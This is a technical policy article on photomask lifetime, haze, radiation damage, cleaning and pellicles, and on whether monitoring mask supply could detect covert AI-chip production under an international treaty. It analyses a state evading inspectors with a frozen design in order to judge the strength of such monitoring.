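# Photomask lifetime, frozen chip designs and the monitoring of mask supply

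## What is a photomask, and why might treaty inspectors watch the supply of masks?

A photomask, or mask, is a flat plate that carries the pattern of one layer of a computer chip. A machine called a scanner shines light onto the mask and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory builds its chips. Each of a chip's many layers needs at least one mask of its own, so the physical form of a chip design is a mask set, which contains from several dozen to over a hundred plates.

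Several groups have drafted international agreements to restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems. These drafts rely heavily on controlling accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run such systems, so an agreement would fail if a state could make accelerators in secret. Inspectors could look for secret production at chip factories (fabs), scanner makers or mask makers. Whether mask makers are a good place to look depends on how chip printing works.

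### How a scanner prints a layer

The fab first spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive film, over the wafer. The scanner then sweeps a band of light across the mask while moving the wafer in step, which projects the pattern onto the resist at a quarter of its size on the mask. Each exposure covers a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, called a field, and the scanner repeats this field by field until it has covered the whole wafer, which takes several dozen exposures. A developer fluid dissolves the resist that the light has changed and leaves the rest as a stencil. The fab etches the material exposed by the openings, or implants atoms in it, and then strips off the remaining resist. It repeats the process with the next mask, which has to line up with the finished layers to within a few nanometres.

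Large AI chips nearly fill the exposure field. Nvidia's H100 chip measures 814 square millimetres and a full field is 858, so one exposure prints one layer of a single chip. Policy papers commonly use the H100 as their unit of computing capacity (the "H100-equivalent").

### Optical masks, EUV masks and pellicles

An optical mask is a plate of very pure quartz glass with a light-absorbing film on one face. Light passes through the plate wherever the mask maker has removed the film. Advanced optical lithography uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

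The newest processes also use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs light of this wavelength, so an EUV mask is a mirror rather than a transparent plate. Dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon reflect the light, and a patterned layer on top absorbs it in places. Air also absorbs EUV, so the process takes place in a vacuum.

Both kinds of mask need protection from dust, because a particle on the pattern would print as a defect in every field of every wafer. They are usually protected by a pellicle, a thin membrane that a frame holds a few millimetres above the mask. Particles then land on the membrane, where they are too far out of focus to print. An EUV pellicle is much harder to make than an optical one, because the membrane absorbs some of the light, which crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and back.

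Mask plates have been 6 inches square for decades, according to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*. ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV scanners, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, want to move to 12-inch plates for the next generation of machines. ASML (2026) targets a pilot line in 2031 and readiness for production in 2033, so the 6-inch plate remains the standard for the rest of this decade.

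### How many masks make a set

Wavelength decides much of the count. The finest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure (the half-pitch is the width of a line in a dense row of equal lines and gaps) follows a simple formula:

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture of the optics (a measure of how wide a cone of light they gather), and k₁ is a factor that reflects the difficulty of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best 193-nanometre scanners have an NA of 1.35, which gives them a lower limit of about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, has a lower limit of about 10 nanometres. Real processes stay somewhat above both limits.

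The tightest wires in a "7-nanometre" chip have a half-pitch of around 20 nanometres. EUV can print them in one exposure, but a fab using a 193-nanometre scanner has to split the layer over several masks, with neighbouring lines on different masks, and print the parts one after another. Engineers call this multi-patterning. Some versions replace part of the extra printing with deposition and etching, but still need additional masks to trim the lines.

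In Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussion *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the mask-software company D2S, said that before EUV arrived, at around the 7-nanometre generation, the number of masks was rising sharply, to "over 100 in some cases". EUV reduced the number because one EUV exposure replaces two or three at 193 nanometres. Fujimura added that companies that cannot get EUV would have to consider triple or quadruple patterning to reach 7 nanometres or below.

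Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 60 patterned layers, 20 of which are too fine for a single 193-nanometre exposure. If EUV is used for those 20, each layer needs one mask and the set has 60. Triple patterning would require three masks for each of the 20, bringing the set to 40 + 3 × 20 = 100.

China's advanced fabs are of this second sort. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and how the chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have bought and repurposed older 193-nanometre immersion scanners. China may eventually have its own EUV machines. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report of a Chinese prototype that would not be commercially viable before 2030. Until China has working EUV machines,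 its advanced fabs will need a great many optical masks.

### What a treaty on AI chips would monitor

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. It sets out the full text of a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would ban very large training runs and require the owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. These rules cover existing chips, while Article VI covers new ones.

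Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip fabs and of "key inputs to chip production". The aim is to track every new AI chip from the fab to its installation in a declared facility, and to prevent any unmonitored supply chain. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic chips, which do the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside them. It would continue through testing, packaging (which joins logic and memory into one unit) and assembly. If the technical body could not track production at a plant, AI chip production there would stop until it could. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap total annual output, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave.

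Sales of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment need a consensus of the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule is stricter for equipment because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many years.

In their notes to the article, Scher and colleagues suggest that a good start would be to monitor HBM, logic fabrication and the later steps, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". They argue that this is feasible because so few firms are involved. TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and only ASML sells EUV scanners.

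Neither the article nor its notes mention masks. The wording could cover them, since "key inputs" is an open-ended phrase and the draft leaves most definitions to annexes that nobody has written yet. By the durability argument, a mask would belong with the machines, because it can be used to make chips for as long as it lasts.

### Does any published proposal name masks?

At least one proposal would have inspectors track masks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of items that are critical to making frontier chips. The register's first tier covers scanners, chip-design software and inspection tools. Its second tier covers components and consumables, including "EUV photomasks (reticles), blanks, and pellicles". "Reticle" is another word for mask, and a blank is a plate without a pattern. Suppliers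 would have to declare these items and keep tamper-resistant records of each transfer. Inspectors would check the records against barcodes or radio tags and visit suppliers and fabs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention masks only in that one line. They do not discuss how long a mask lasts or how many a fab needs, and they list masks in the same tier as process gases and photoresists, which a fab does use up. They name only EUV masks, so a fab that prints everything at 193 nanometres would need none of the masks on their list, even though its mask sets would be the largest.

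Other papers focus on the lithography scanner. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential paper on verifying limits on AI training, suggests that countries could detect each other's new fabs by monitoring the supply chain of lithography equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a system that would keep accounts of cutting-edge chip-making machines, monitor procurement and perhaps put cameras and gate checks at the most centralised suppliers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives EUV machines and silicon wafers as examples of equipment and materials to restrict.

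In *How to Catch a GPU*, a recent survey, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals into tables, and no row is about masks. But they merged similar policies into broad categories, and one of the eight is the proposal that lists EUV masks, so the tables cannot show that the other seven leave masks out. The literature supports only the weaker claim that masks have appeared as an item on a list, while the proposals focus mainly on scanners, fabs and finished chips.

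### The case for watching masks

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for upstream monitoring of the chip industry as a whole because a narrow supply chain has few sources to track and few facilities to monitor. The argument applies quite well to advanced masks, which come from a small number of places. A few specialist firms sell them, including Dai Nippon Printing, Tekscend (formerly part of Toppan), Photronics and Hoya, and the biggest chipmakers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, run their own mask shops. All of them need electron-beam machines to write the pattern onto the blank, which is slow and expensive, and tools to inspect and repair the result.

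Masks are also easy to track. Each design has dozens of masks, while the chips run to the hundreds of thousands. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), a survey of how to secure chip production, notes that masks already contain barcodes and mask IDs. According to the same survey, the foundry typically sends the mask data to an outside mask shop, so inspectors could monitor the shipment of masks from the shop to the foundry. This works less well at the leading edge, where the in-house mask shops are, because a mask that never leaves the company creates no shipment. Inspectors would then need access to the shop itself.

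The strongest reason to watch masks is that each set is tied to a particular chip design. A new chip needs a new mask set, and even a modest revision needs new masks for the layers it changes. Because the masks must be made before the first wafer can be printed, inspectors who saw an unexplained order for a full advanced set would have months of warning before any chips came out. The mask patterns are also evidence of what the fab intends to print, which would help inspectors check compliance with rules that allow a fab to manufacture only authorised designs, such as those *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions.

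Monitoring masks might help where monitoring EUV machines fails. A fab with older scanners buys no EUV equipment, so an inspector who counts EUV machines learns nothing about it, but it needs more masks per design than an EUV fab. However, nearly every chip depends on optical masks, so the trade in them is much larger and more ordinary than the trade in EUV masks, and inspectors would need far more than a count of shipments to identify the masks for an accelerator.

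### The escape

This reasoning assumes that chip production causes mask production, but the two are only loosely linked. A fab uses up silicon, resist and gases with every wafer, but it reuses the same masks for every wafer of a given design, returning them to storage after exposure. New masks are therefore mostly a sign of new designs and a poor measure of how many chips a fab is making.

Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the same Semiconductor Engineering panel, used the B-2 bomber to illustrate the cost of masks for small runs. Only 19 of the bombers exist, so new electronics for the whole fleet would need 19 chips plus spares, and the masks for so few chips are expensive even by military standards. If a mask set costs roughly $10 million, that is more than $500,000 per chip for 19 chips and $100 per chip for 100,000. Both runs need the same mask set, so they leave the same trace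 with the mask makers.

A state that wanted to evade mask monitoring could obtain one mask set for a capable accelerator, perhaps with a few spares, and print that design for years without revising it. A design used this way is called a frozen design. The state might print it in a hidden fab, meaning an undeclared factory or an undeclared line inside a declared one. After the first sets, the programme might order almost no masks, so inspectors who watched only the mask trade could not tell whether a hidden fab was operating.

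Such a state would need more than masks. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because a plant of the necessary size and complexity is infeasible to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, the scenario applies mainly to hidden lines in declared fabs, or to a later time when useful accelerators are easier to make. Extra layers of monitoring would matter most in this scenario, because the other defences would already have failed.

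How well the escape works depends on the quantities involved. About sixty of the largest chips fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer and some of them will be faulty, so 100,000 large accelerators with one such chip each take a few thousand wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 100,000 is only half a percent. That is still a lot of computing power for inspectors to miss. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the size at which their draft bans training outright. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

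Each mask in the set has to print every one of those few thousand wafers. One set could last the whole programme if masks routinely survive that many. If they wear out after a few hundred, the state has to keep ordering replacements from a mask maker, and each order is another chance of discovery. Lifetimes may differ between the two kinds of mask. The Semiconductor Engineering interviewer suggested to the panel that EUV masks "get used up faster".

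## What limits the life of an optical mask, in use and in storage?

An optical mask ages because 193-nanometre light sets off chemical reactions on its surface and because it needs occasional cleaning. Nothing touches the pattern during printing, so there is no wear from contact. With good care, a mask can age very slowly. At a panel in October 2024, Glen Scheid, operations manager of the mask centre at the memory-chip maker Micron, spoke of "hundreds of thousands of wafers from a 193i mask" (193i is 193-nanometre immersion lithography). Semiconductor Engineering reported the remark in *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV*.

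If that holds for accelerators, one mask could print the few thousand wafers needed for 100,000 large chips many times over. Some published measurements suggest much shorter lifetimes. In the early 2000s, masks grew visible deposits after the equivalent of two or three thousand wafers. In a bench test published in 2017, the features on a mask widened by up to 11 nanometres after the equivalent of about 32,000 wafers. Whether these figures contradict Scheid's depends on what each figure measures and, to a surprising degree, on how dry the air around the mask was.

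### How haze forms

Haze is crystals or residue that grow on an optical mask under ultraviolet light and eventually print as defects. The most common kind is ammonium sulfate, a salt whose ingredients are hard to keep away from a mask. Mask shops have traditionally cleaned masks with sulfuric acid and ammonia solutions, which leave traces on the glass. The glue that holds the pellicle is another source. Franklin Kalk of DuPont warned that removing it leaves sulfate on the surface (Levenson, 2008, *Haze and sun for mask symposium*). Pellicles, glue and storage boxes also give off vapours, and fab air contains small amounts of ammonia and acids.

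Semiconductor Digest's *Haze control* (2004) describes how the mask maker DuPont Photomasks told these sources apart. The company first checked masks its customers were using in production. After less than 1 kilojoule of total exposure, a deposit covered the exposed part of the glass on the back of the mask. It did not yet affect printing, and the fabs' usual inspection of the patterned side would have missed it. The air inside a production scanner was already very clean, with ammonia below one part per billion.

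The engineers then reproduced the haze in a laboratory. They took a mask that had been through a new, more thorough cleaning and let contaminated air reach only its edges, and haze formed from the air alone. They also exposed a mask with ordinary cleaning residues in air that contained no detectable sulfates or amines, and haze formed on that mask too. Contaminated air and cleaning residues can each cause haze without the other, so a fab with clean air can still get haze from a badly rinsed mask.

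A photon of the scanner's 193-nanometre light has enough energy to break the bonds in most materials, and the fragments react to form salts. Zavecz and Kasprowicz (2007), in *Rapid and precise monitor of reticle haze*, call the places where crystals start "seed sites". These are flaws in the glass, spots that a repair has damaged, or places where the etching has cut under the edge of the chrome. Longer wavelengths do much less harm. Industry surveys found haze about ten times as often on 193-nanometre masks as on masks for the older 248-nanometre scanners.

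Water vapour speeds up the reaction, which continues after the light goes off. Once the mask is back in its box, vapours from the pellicle, the glue and the box continue to feed the crystals, according to Entegris' *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*. Levenson (2008) also reported from the wider industry that seed crystals can keep growing in storage, so a mask stored in good condition can develop defects before it is next used.

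Removing the sulfate did not end the problem. Semiconductor Digest's *Organic growth on pattern side of reticles gives rise to new progressive* (2005) reports on three masks that grew deposits rich in organic compounds despite having less sulfate than usual. Their chemistry suggested substances such as ammonium oxalate and cyanuric acid. These organic deposits grew faster than the earlier ones. Bhattacharyya and his co-authors compared the closed space under the pellicle to the flask in the 1953 Miller-Urey experiment, in which an electric discharge turned a few simple gases into amino acids. They argued that changing the ingredients changes what grows.

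A more recent kind of haze comes from the mask itself. Many advanced optical masks are phase-shift masks, whose dark areas let through a little light, out of step with the rest, to sharpen the edges of the image. These areas are usually made of a film of molybdenum silicide (MoSi), a compound of molybdenum and silicon that often also contains nitrogen and oxygen. Kuroki, Matsui and Kojima (2024), in *Evaluation and countermeasures verification of haze on ArF PSM*, traced particles of molybdenum oxide and ammonium molybdate to this film. They suspected that cleaning fluid dissolves some molybdenum and leaves it on the clear glass, where light later turns it into particles. An accelerated test produced heavy haze on the glass, as they expected. Covering the film with a protective layer made the masks more than four times as resistant to haze.

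### What haze does to the chips

A thin deposit of haze absorbs and scatters light. The scanner then has to expose each field for longer to print features at the right size, which slows production. Because haze is uneven, an exposure that gives lines the right width in one part of the chip gives the wrong width in another.

Zavecz and Kasprowicz argue that haze does harm well before anyone notices it. Early haze narrows the range of focus and exposure within which a feature prints properly, so ordinary variation in the process starts to produce bad chips. Inspecting the mask directly took over three hours with the tools of the time, and it found haze only after a good deal had built up. They proposed instead measuring nine points in each of 15 test exposures on a wafer, which takes about ten minutes. Zavecz's company sold the software for this analysis, so the comparison is not neutral, but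 it is plausible that a fab can lose yield for some time before it finds out why.

Large accelerators are especially vulnerable to mask defects because a single chip can fill the field. A defect that prints would spoil only one chip in fifty if the field held fifty small chips, but when one chip fills the field, it appears in every chip on every wafer. The maker can tolerate it only if it falls in a part of the chip that has a spare or can be switched off.

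### Preventing and removing haze

To reduce the residues, some mask shops have replaced sulfuric acid in their cleaning altogether, and others rinse more thoroughly. *Haze control* put the permissible residue on a 193-nanometre mask at about a tenth of that on a 248-nanometre mask. One later method treats the mask with ultraviolet light at 172 nanometres and then rinses it in hot purified water. *Ultra-Trace Sulfate Ion Removal on Photomasks for Haze Reduction* reports that this left 50 percent less sulfate than traditional cleaning on a MoSi surface, and 80 percent less on quartz.

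The other main defence is dry air. In 2007 Entegris, which sells contamination-control equipment, tested a storage system with Inotera, a Taiwanese chipmaker that had a persistent haze problem. Inotera wanted to print 20,000 wafers with a mask before having to clean it. The system flushed the mask's box with extremely dry, clean air whenever the mask was in storage, and a purifier in the box protected the mask on the way to the scanner. Nitrogen-filled cabinets and simpler purges had already helped, but Entegris reported that its own system improved performance more than fourfold. Inotera raised its target to 70,000 wafers and decided to use the system for every phase-shift mask in its new fab from June 2007.

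The account is a sales document. It does not state how many masks were in the trial, and the 70,000 figure is a target, not a result. But the approach spread, and three years later *Reticle haze control* (Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier, 2010) described low-humidity storage as an industry standard. That paper was about Entegris's own invention, though mask users elsewhere also built dry stores.

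A fab can also remove haze once it has formed. The traditional way is to send the mask to a mask shop, which takes off the pellicle and washes the plate. According to figures Levenson reported from Rave, which was launching an alternative in 2008, a wet clean cost $6,000 and took at least three days, so a fab that could not wait needed a second mask for $100,000. Rave's machine vaporised the haze in the fab, using a laser that shone through the pellicle. This took eight hours and cost about $1,500.

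Woo, Hwang and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics and issues of haze management in a wafer fabrication environment*, later tested a laser process of this sort. They found that it extends mask life and keeps feature sizes steadier than wet cleaning does. But some of the small changes it caused would probably be a problem for the most advanced chips, and its success depended on whether the ingredients of the haze stayed on the mask afterwards. They wrote that no available method stops every instance of haze.

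### From wafers to dose on the mask

Haze is largely a matter of cleanliness, and a fab can remove it. Damage to the pattern itself builds up with the total amount of light, which engineers measure in kilojoules per square centimetre of mask (kJ/cm²). Comparing a laboratory dose with a number of wafers takes a short calculation:

$$D = \frac{W \times F \times E}{M^2 \times T}$$

Here D is the dose on the mask, W the number of wafers, F the number of exposures per wafer and E the dose the photoresist needs. M is the reduction factor of the optics, which is 4, and T is the share of light leaving the mask that reaches the wafer. M is squared because the image shrinks in both directions. Light that passes through 16 square millimetres of mask lands on 1 square millimetre of wafer, so each point on the mask receives a sixteenth of the dose at the wafer, plus whatever the optics lose on the way.

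For example, if a wafer needs 80 exposures (including partial fields at the edge), the resist needs 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and the optics lose half the light, then the mask receives 80 × 0.03 / (16 × 0.5) = 0.3 joules per square centimetre for each wafer.

Published conversions are close to this. In the 2017 bench test, 10 kJ/cm² corresponded to more than 32,000 wafers, or about 0.31 J/cm² per wafer. Bartlau, Faure and Wagner (2010), in *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks*, an IBM patent application, equated 50 kJ/cm² with 100,000 wafers, or 0.5 J/cm² per wafer. So 1 kJ/cm² corresponds to roughly 2,000 to 3,200 wafers. DuPont Photomasks' early haze appeared at under 1 kJ. If that figure is per square centimetre, as mask doses usually are, the haze appeared within about 2,000 to 3,200 wafers.

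### Radiation damage

To study what the light does to MoSi, Bartlau and colleagues placed two masks in a chamber and scanned a 193-nanometre laser over about 25 of the 121 test sites on each, up to a dose of 100 kJ/cm². One mask had an attenuated film, which passes 6 percent of the light and is the standard type for phase-shift masks. The other had an opaque MoSi film. The air contained less than one part per million of water in some runs and had a relative humidity of about 20 percent in others.

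In humid air the lines widened and the gaps between them narrowed, while in dry air the features hardly changed, even at the full dose. Electron microscope images showed a layer of oxidised MoSi on the surface. The explanation is that the light breaks down water vapour, producing substances such as atomic oxygen, hydroxyl and hydrogen peroxide that strongly oxidise the film. The oxide takes up more room than the material it replaces, so the lines widen. Only light with a wavelength below about 240 nanometres causes this oxidation, so it doesn't affect masks for the coarser layers that a fab prints at 248 nanometres.

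The growth followed a simple rule:

$$G = K\sqrt{D}$$

G is the widening of a feature in nanometres, D is the dose in kJ/cm² and K is a constant that depends on the film and the humidity. Because of the square root, the widening slows as the dose accumulates, and doubling it takes four times the dose.

Bartlau and colleagues give 3 nanometres as the most that the features of an advanced mask should grow in use. Features of this kind, whose width a fab must control tightly, have a *critical dimension* (CD), and its drift is one of the main measures of mask wear. Solving the rule for a growth of 3 nanometres, and dividing by 0.5 joules per wafer, gives the number of wafers that each film could print:

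| MoSi film | Relative humidity | K | Dose at 3 nm of growth | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuated | about 20% | 1.77 | 2.9 kJ/cm² | 5,700 |
| Opaque | about 20% | 0.74 | 16 kJ/cm² | 33,000 |
| High-transmission | 10% | about 5 | 0.36 kJ/cm² | 700 |
| High-transmission | 0.004% | below 0.1 | over 900 kJ/cm² | over 1.8 million |

The K values are IBM's, and the other figures are calculated from them. The last row should not be taken literally, since it goes far beyond any dose that IBM tested. The last two rows describe the same film and differ only in the humidity of the air. Their K values imply that K rises with about the square root of humidity, so halving the humidity would roughly double the number of wafers.

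Chrome, the older material for the dark parts of a mask, has a similar weakness. Under 193-nanometre light, chromium oxide builds up on the sides of the features and some chromium spreads onto the clear glass. *Binary 193nm photomasks aging phenomenon study* (Dufaye, Sartelli and colleagues, 2011) reports both effects on masks that had printed high volumes of 90- and 65-nanometre chips over long periods. The exposure dose that the fab needed and the line widths on its wafers drifted along with the mask features. *Cr migration on 193nm binary photomasks* (Bruley, Burr and colleagues, 2009) concludes that the only way to avoid chrome migration is to avoid reactions with water vapour.

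Mask makers responded with tougher films. Servin, Belledent and colleagues (2011), in *193-nm radiation durability study of MoSi binary mask and resulting lithographic performance*, built on earlier work showing that opaque MoSi is less sensitive than chrome. Yamazaki, Gorai and colleagues (2011), in *Attenuated phase-shift mask with high tolerance for 193nm radiation damage*, changed the composition of the attenuated film and reduced the damage by 40 percent. They worked on the film because supplying very dry air to every scanner would be expensive.

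Hoya went further and removed molybdenum from the film. Nozawa, Shishido and colleagues, in *Advanced Binary Film for 193nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32nm Node*, exposed MoSi and tantalum films to 30 kJ/cm² in air at 50 percent humidity, which is more humid than a typical mask store. An oxide layer grew on the MoSi, while the tantalum surface did not change. They then exposed a patterned tantalum mask to 100 kJ/cm², the equivalent of 200,000 to 320,000 wafers. Its features shifted by less than 1.5 nanometres, according to Hoya's written account in Nikon Precision's *Advanced Binary Film for 193 nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32 nm Node*. Hoya was testing its own product, and an opaque tantalum film cannot replace a phase-shift film on every layer. Hoya has since developed a phase-shift film of silicon nitride, also without molybdenum.

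### How 32,000 wafers fits with "hundreds of thousands"

The bench test of 2017 used a phase-shift mask for the contact holes of a 40-nanometre logic chip. The engineers left one copy of the chip pattern on the mask unexposed and aged another with 10 kJ/cm² of light. The features on the aged copy widened by up to 11 nanometres. That is about twice the 5.6 nanometres that IBM's rule predicts for attenuated film at 20 percent humidity (1.77 × √10), so the film or the air on the bench was less favourable than in IBM's tests.

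Yet the mask was still usable. The engineers printed wafers with both copies and judged the effect on the wafer negligible, at least up to that dose. This is partly because the pattern shrinks fourfold when printed, so 11 nanometres on the mask becomes less than 3 on the wafer, although errors in very dense patterns print larger than dividing by four suggests. The experiment ended at 32,000 wafers, so that figure is a lower bound on the life of that mask. A fab that strictly applied IBM's limit of 3 nanometres would have retired a mask that still printed well.

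This accounts for only part of the gap. By the square-root rule, growth on the same mask after 300,000 wafers under the same conditions would be about 34 nanometres. That is more than 8 nanometres on the wafer, far too much for an advanced layer, so Micron's masks must age more slowly than the one on the bench.

Dry air would be enough to explain it. Most 193-nanometre scanners now flush the space around the mask with clean, dry air, and IBM's masks showed little or no growth in dry air at 100 kJ/cm², a dose that IBM equates to 200,000 wafers. A more durable film would also help. Scheid did not say which films Micron uses or how dry it keeps them, so this explanation is inferred from the laboratory results. Laboratory tests also compress years of use into days. Each pulse of IBM's laser was several orders of magnitude more intense than a scanner's, and Bartlau and colleagues cautioned that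 this might affect the total damage.

Scheid's figure is one manager's remark at a panel, and he described Micron as pushing mask lifetime "to the limits", so it is probably near the top of the range. Memory makers also have an unusually strong reason to extend the life of their masks, because they print the same design in enormous volumes. But the figure has earlier support in a 2008 filing, in which Bartlau and colleagues wrote that makers of memory and microprocessors might use a mask for 100,000 wafers or more, while low-volume chips might need 1,000 or fewer.

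Newer public figures are scarce, partly because research on mask life has moved to EUV. *Photomask Technology 2025* (Melvin and Philipsen, 2025), the proceedings of the field's main American conference, lists a session on mask life whose papers all concern EUV, and a single poster about haze on 193-nanometre masks. In a Semiconductor Engineering panel from the same year, *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of Micron called non-EUV mask technology "quite mature" and said that EUV masks do not last as long.

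A hidden programme would expose its masks much less than Micron does. At 0.5 J/cm² per wafer, 5,000 wafers would give a mask a total dose of 2.5 kJ/cm². By IBM's rule, that dose would widen the features of an ordinary attenuated film by 2.8 nanometres even at 20 percent humidity, which is just inside the strict limit. In reasonably dry air, the growth would be far smaller. Radiation damage would therefore hardly ever force such a programme to replace a mask. Haze might well appear within 5,000 wafers in a careless fab, but the mask would then need cleaning, which it can survive several times.

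### Why a mask cannot be cleaned for ever

Each wet cleaning removes a tiny amount of the film. On an opaque film, this narrows the features and lets slightly more light through the dark areas. On a phase-shift film, it also changes the phase of the light passing through, which depends on the film's thickness. A new mask has a certain tolerance for these changes, and each cleaning uses up some of it. Replacing the pellicle adds other risks.

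Hoya measured the effect of cleaning on its tantalum film. One cycle was ten minutes each in ozonated water, an ammonia and peroxide solution and hot water, followed by a rinse. After six cycles the features had shifted by less than 0.5 nanometres, or less than 0.1 per cleaning. At that rate a tolerance of 3 nanometres would allow dozens of cleanings. Hoya developed the film because conventional ones did worse, so about six cleanings is a more cautious assumption for an ordinary mask, but it is not a measured limit.

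The total life of a mask is then the number of wafers between cleanings multiplied by one more than the number of cleanings. With six cleanings, Inotera's original target of 20,000 wafers between cleanings gives 7 × 20,000 = 140,000 wafers, and its later target of 70,000 gives 490,000. Both totals are in the range that Scheid described, and this calculation does not depend on the radiation tests.

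Tolerances are tightest on the finest layers. Nikon Precision notes that stricter line-width rules allow less change from cleaning, so a fab may clean its masks less often. If 60 masks in a set of 100 carry the finest layers, those 60 would reach their cleaning limit first, while the other 40 could go through many more cleanings.

Cleaning does not remove all damage. Standard cleaning solutions failed to remove the oxide in IBM's experiments, and the 2017 test confirmed that ordinary mask-shop cleaning could not return a MoSi mask to its original dimensions. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect*, described another type of growth on MoSi masks that comes off only with a combination of dry and wet treatment. The evidence for chrome masks is mixed. The 2017 team reported that a standard cleaning and a new pellicle can bring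 one back on target, but in an earlier production case cleaning recovered only a little of the lost precision.

Cleaning can also make haze return sooner. Levenson noted that a wet clean may leave residue from which new crystals form, and the molybdenum haze that Kuroki and colleagues described probably begins in the cleaning fluid. Fabs therefore have a reason to prevent haze, and this is why Inotera sometimes had to buy duplicate mask sets to keep production going while masks were away or under inspection.

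### Years on the shelf

A mask in a dark box receives no 193-nanometre light, so the oxidation that IBM studied stops. Haze is the greater worry, because a mask that already has seed crystals can deteriorate in storage, and even an unused one can pick up contamination. In one test, sulfate built up on a mask while it lay in a certain type of storage box. Static electricity is another hazard, because an electric field can move chromium across the glass without exposure to light, and routine inspection may not detect the change. Dry air slows some of this movement, but strong fields reshape the chrome regardless of humidity.

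The evidence on how long masks keep comes mostly from fabs that make the same chips for many years. *High quality mask storage in an advanced Logic-Fab* (Jähnert and Fritsche, 2012) describes a mask store that Infineon, a German supplier of chips for cars and industry, set up in Dresden in 2008 for a mature fab. The store holds more than 3,000 masks in extremely dry air, continuously monitors temperature, humidity and contamination, and tracks each mask by radio tag. Jähnert and Fritsche report that the long-term stability of masks prone to haze improved significantly, but they give no number of years. Foundries offer their customers similar storage. The *mask service* of UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, includes storage in a controlled environment and regular inspections to extend the masks' lifetime.

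Dufaye and colleagues' chrome masks had clearly aged after long use at high volume, and the fab was still using such masks for critical layers. The 2017 team compared their bench sample with a production mask that had aged "over many years". Both cases combine use and storage, which is arguably a harder test than storage alone.

Some military and industrial chips have been in production for a very long time, but a twenty-year-old mask for an engine controller is weak evidence of how long a mask for an accelerator's finest wires will last. Most old designs have coarse features. In 2008, 60 percent of all masks made were still for features larger than 250 nanometres, according to the industry survey that Levenson reported. Fabs print such features with longer wavelengths, which cause little haze and no MoSi oxidation, and a drift of a few nanometres makes no difference at that size.

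Owners of old designs have a growing reason to look after their masks. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 panel that many tools for making older masks are reaching the end of their lives. A $20 million replacement, written off over five years, adds about $500 an hour to the cost of making masks, which is hard to recover on chips that sell in small numbers.

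Storing an advanced optical mask for five or ten years in dry, clean air looks feasible on this evidence, provided that the fab inspects the mask before using it again and can clean it if necessary. The plate and its film are durable, but the pellicle, the membrane above them, is more delicate. In 2008, pellicle damage was the leading reason fabs sent 193-nanometre masks back to the mask shop.

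## How often must pellicles be replaced?

An optical pellicle commonly lasts for more than 100,000 wafers, whereas most published lifetimes for EUV pellicles are below 10,000 wafers. A busy EUV fab that uses pellicles therefore has to keep buying them for the same masks, even if the chip design never changes. This seems to be a weakness in the frozen-design escape, because a state that stopped ordering masks could still have to order pellicles to protect the ones it has. Whether it would need to order more depends on how many wafers it prints, which kind of light it uses, and whether it uses pellicles at all.

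### How a mask gets a new pellicle

A pellicle consists of a film, a frame and two layers of glue, one between film and frame and the other between frame and mask (Grenon, Peters and Bhattacharyya, 2000, *Tracking down causes of DUV sub-pellicle defects*). To replace it, a mask shop removes the old pellicle, cleans the mask, inspects the pattern for damage, repairs what it can and mounts a new pellicle. On a phase-shift mask, it also measures the phase and transmission again, according to Photronics' *Our Services*. Toppan's *Repell, Reclean, & Recycling* includes a full cleaning with every replacement, so each new pellicle uses up one of the cleanings the mask can survive.

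Fabs typically recheck or clean a mask after a set dose, number of wafers or period of time. They also replace pellicles after accidents, since the film scratches and tears easily. Both large mask makers and smaller shops offer pellicle replacement for optical masks as an ordinary service. Compugraphics, one of the smaller shops, advertises same-day turnaround in *Pellicle Replacement*.

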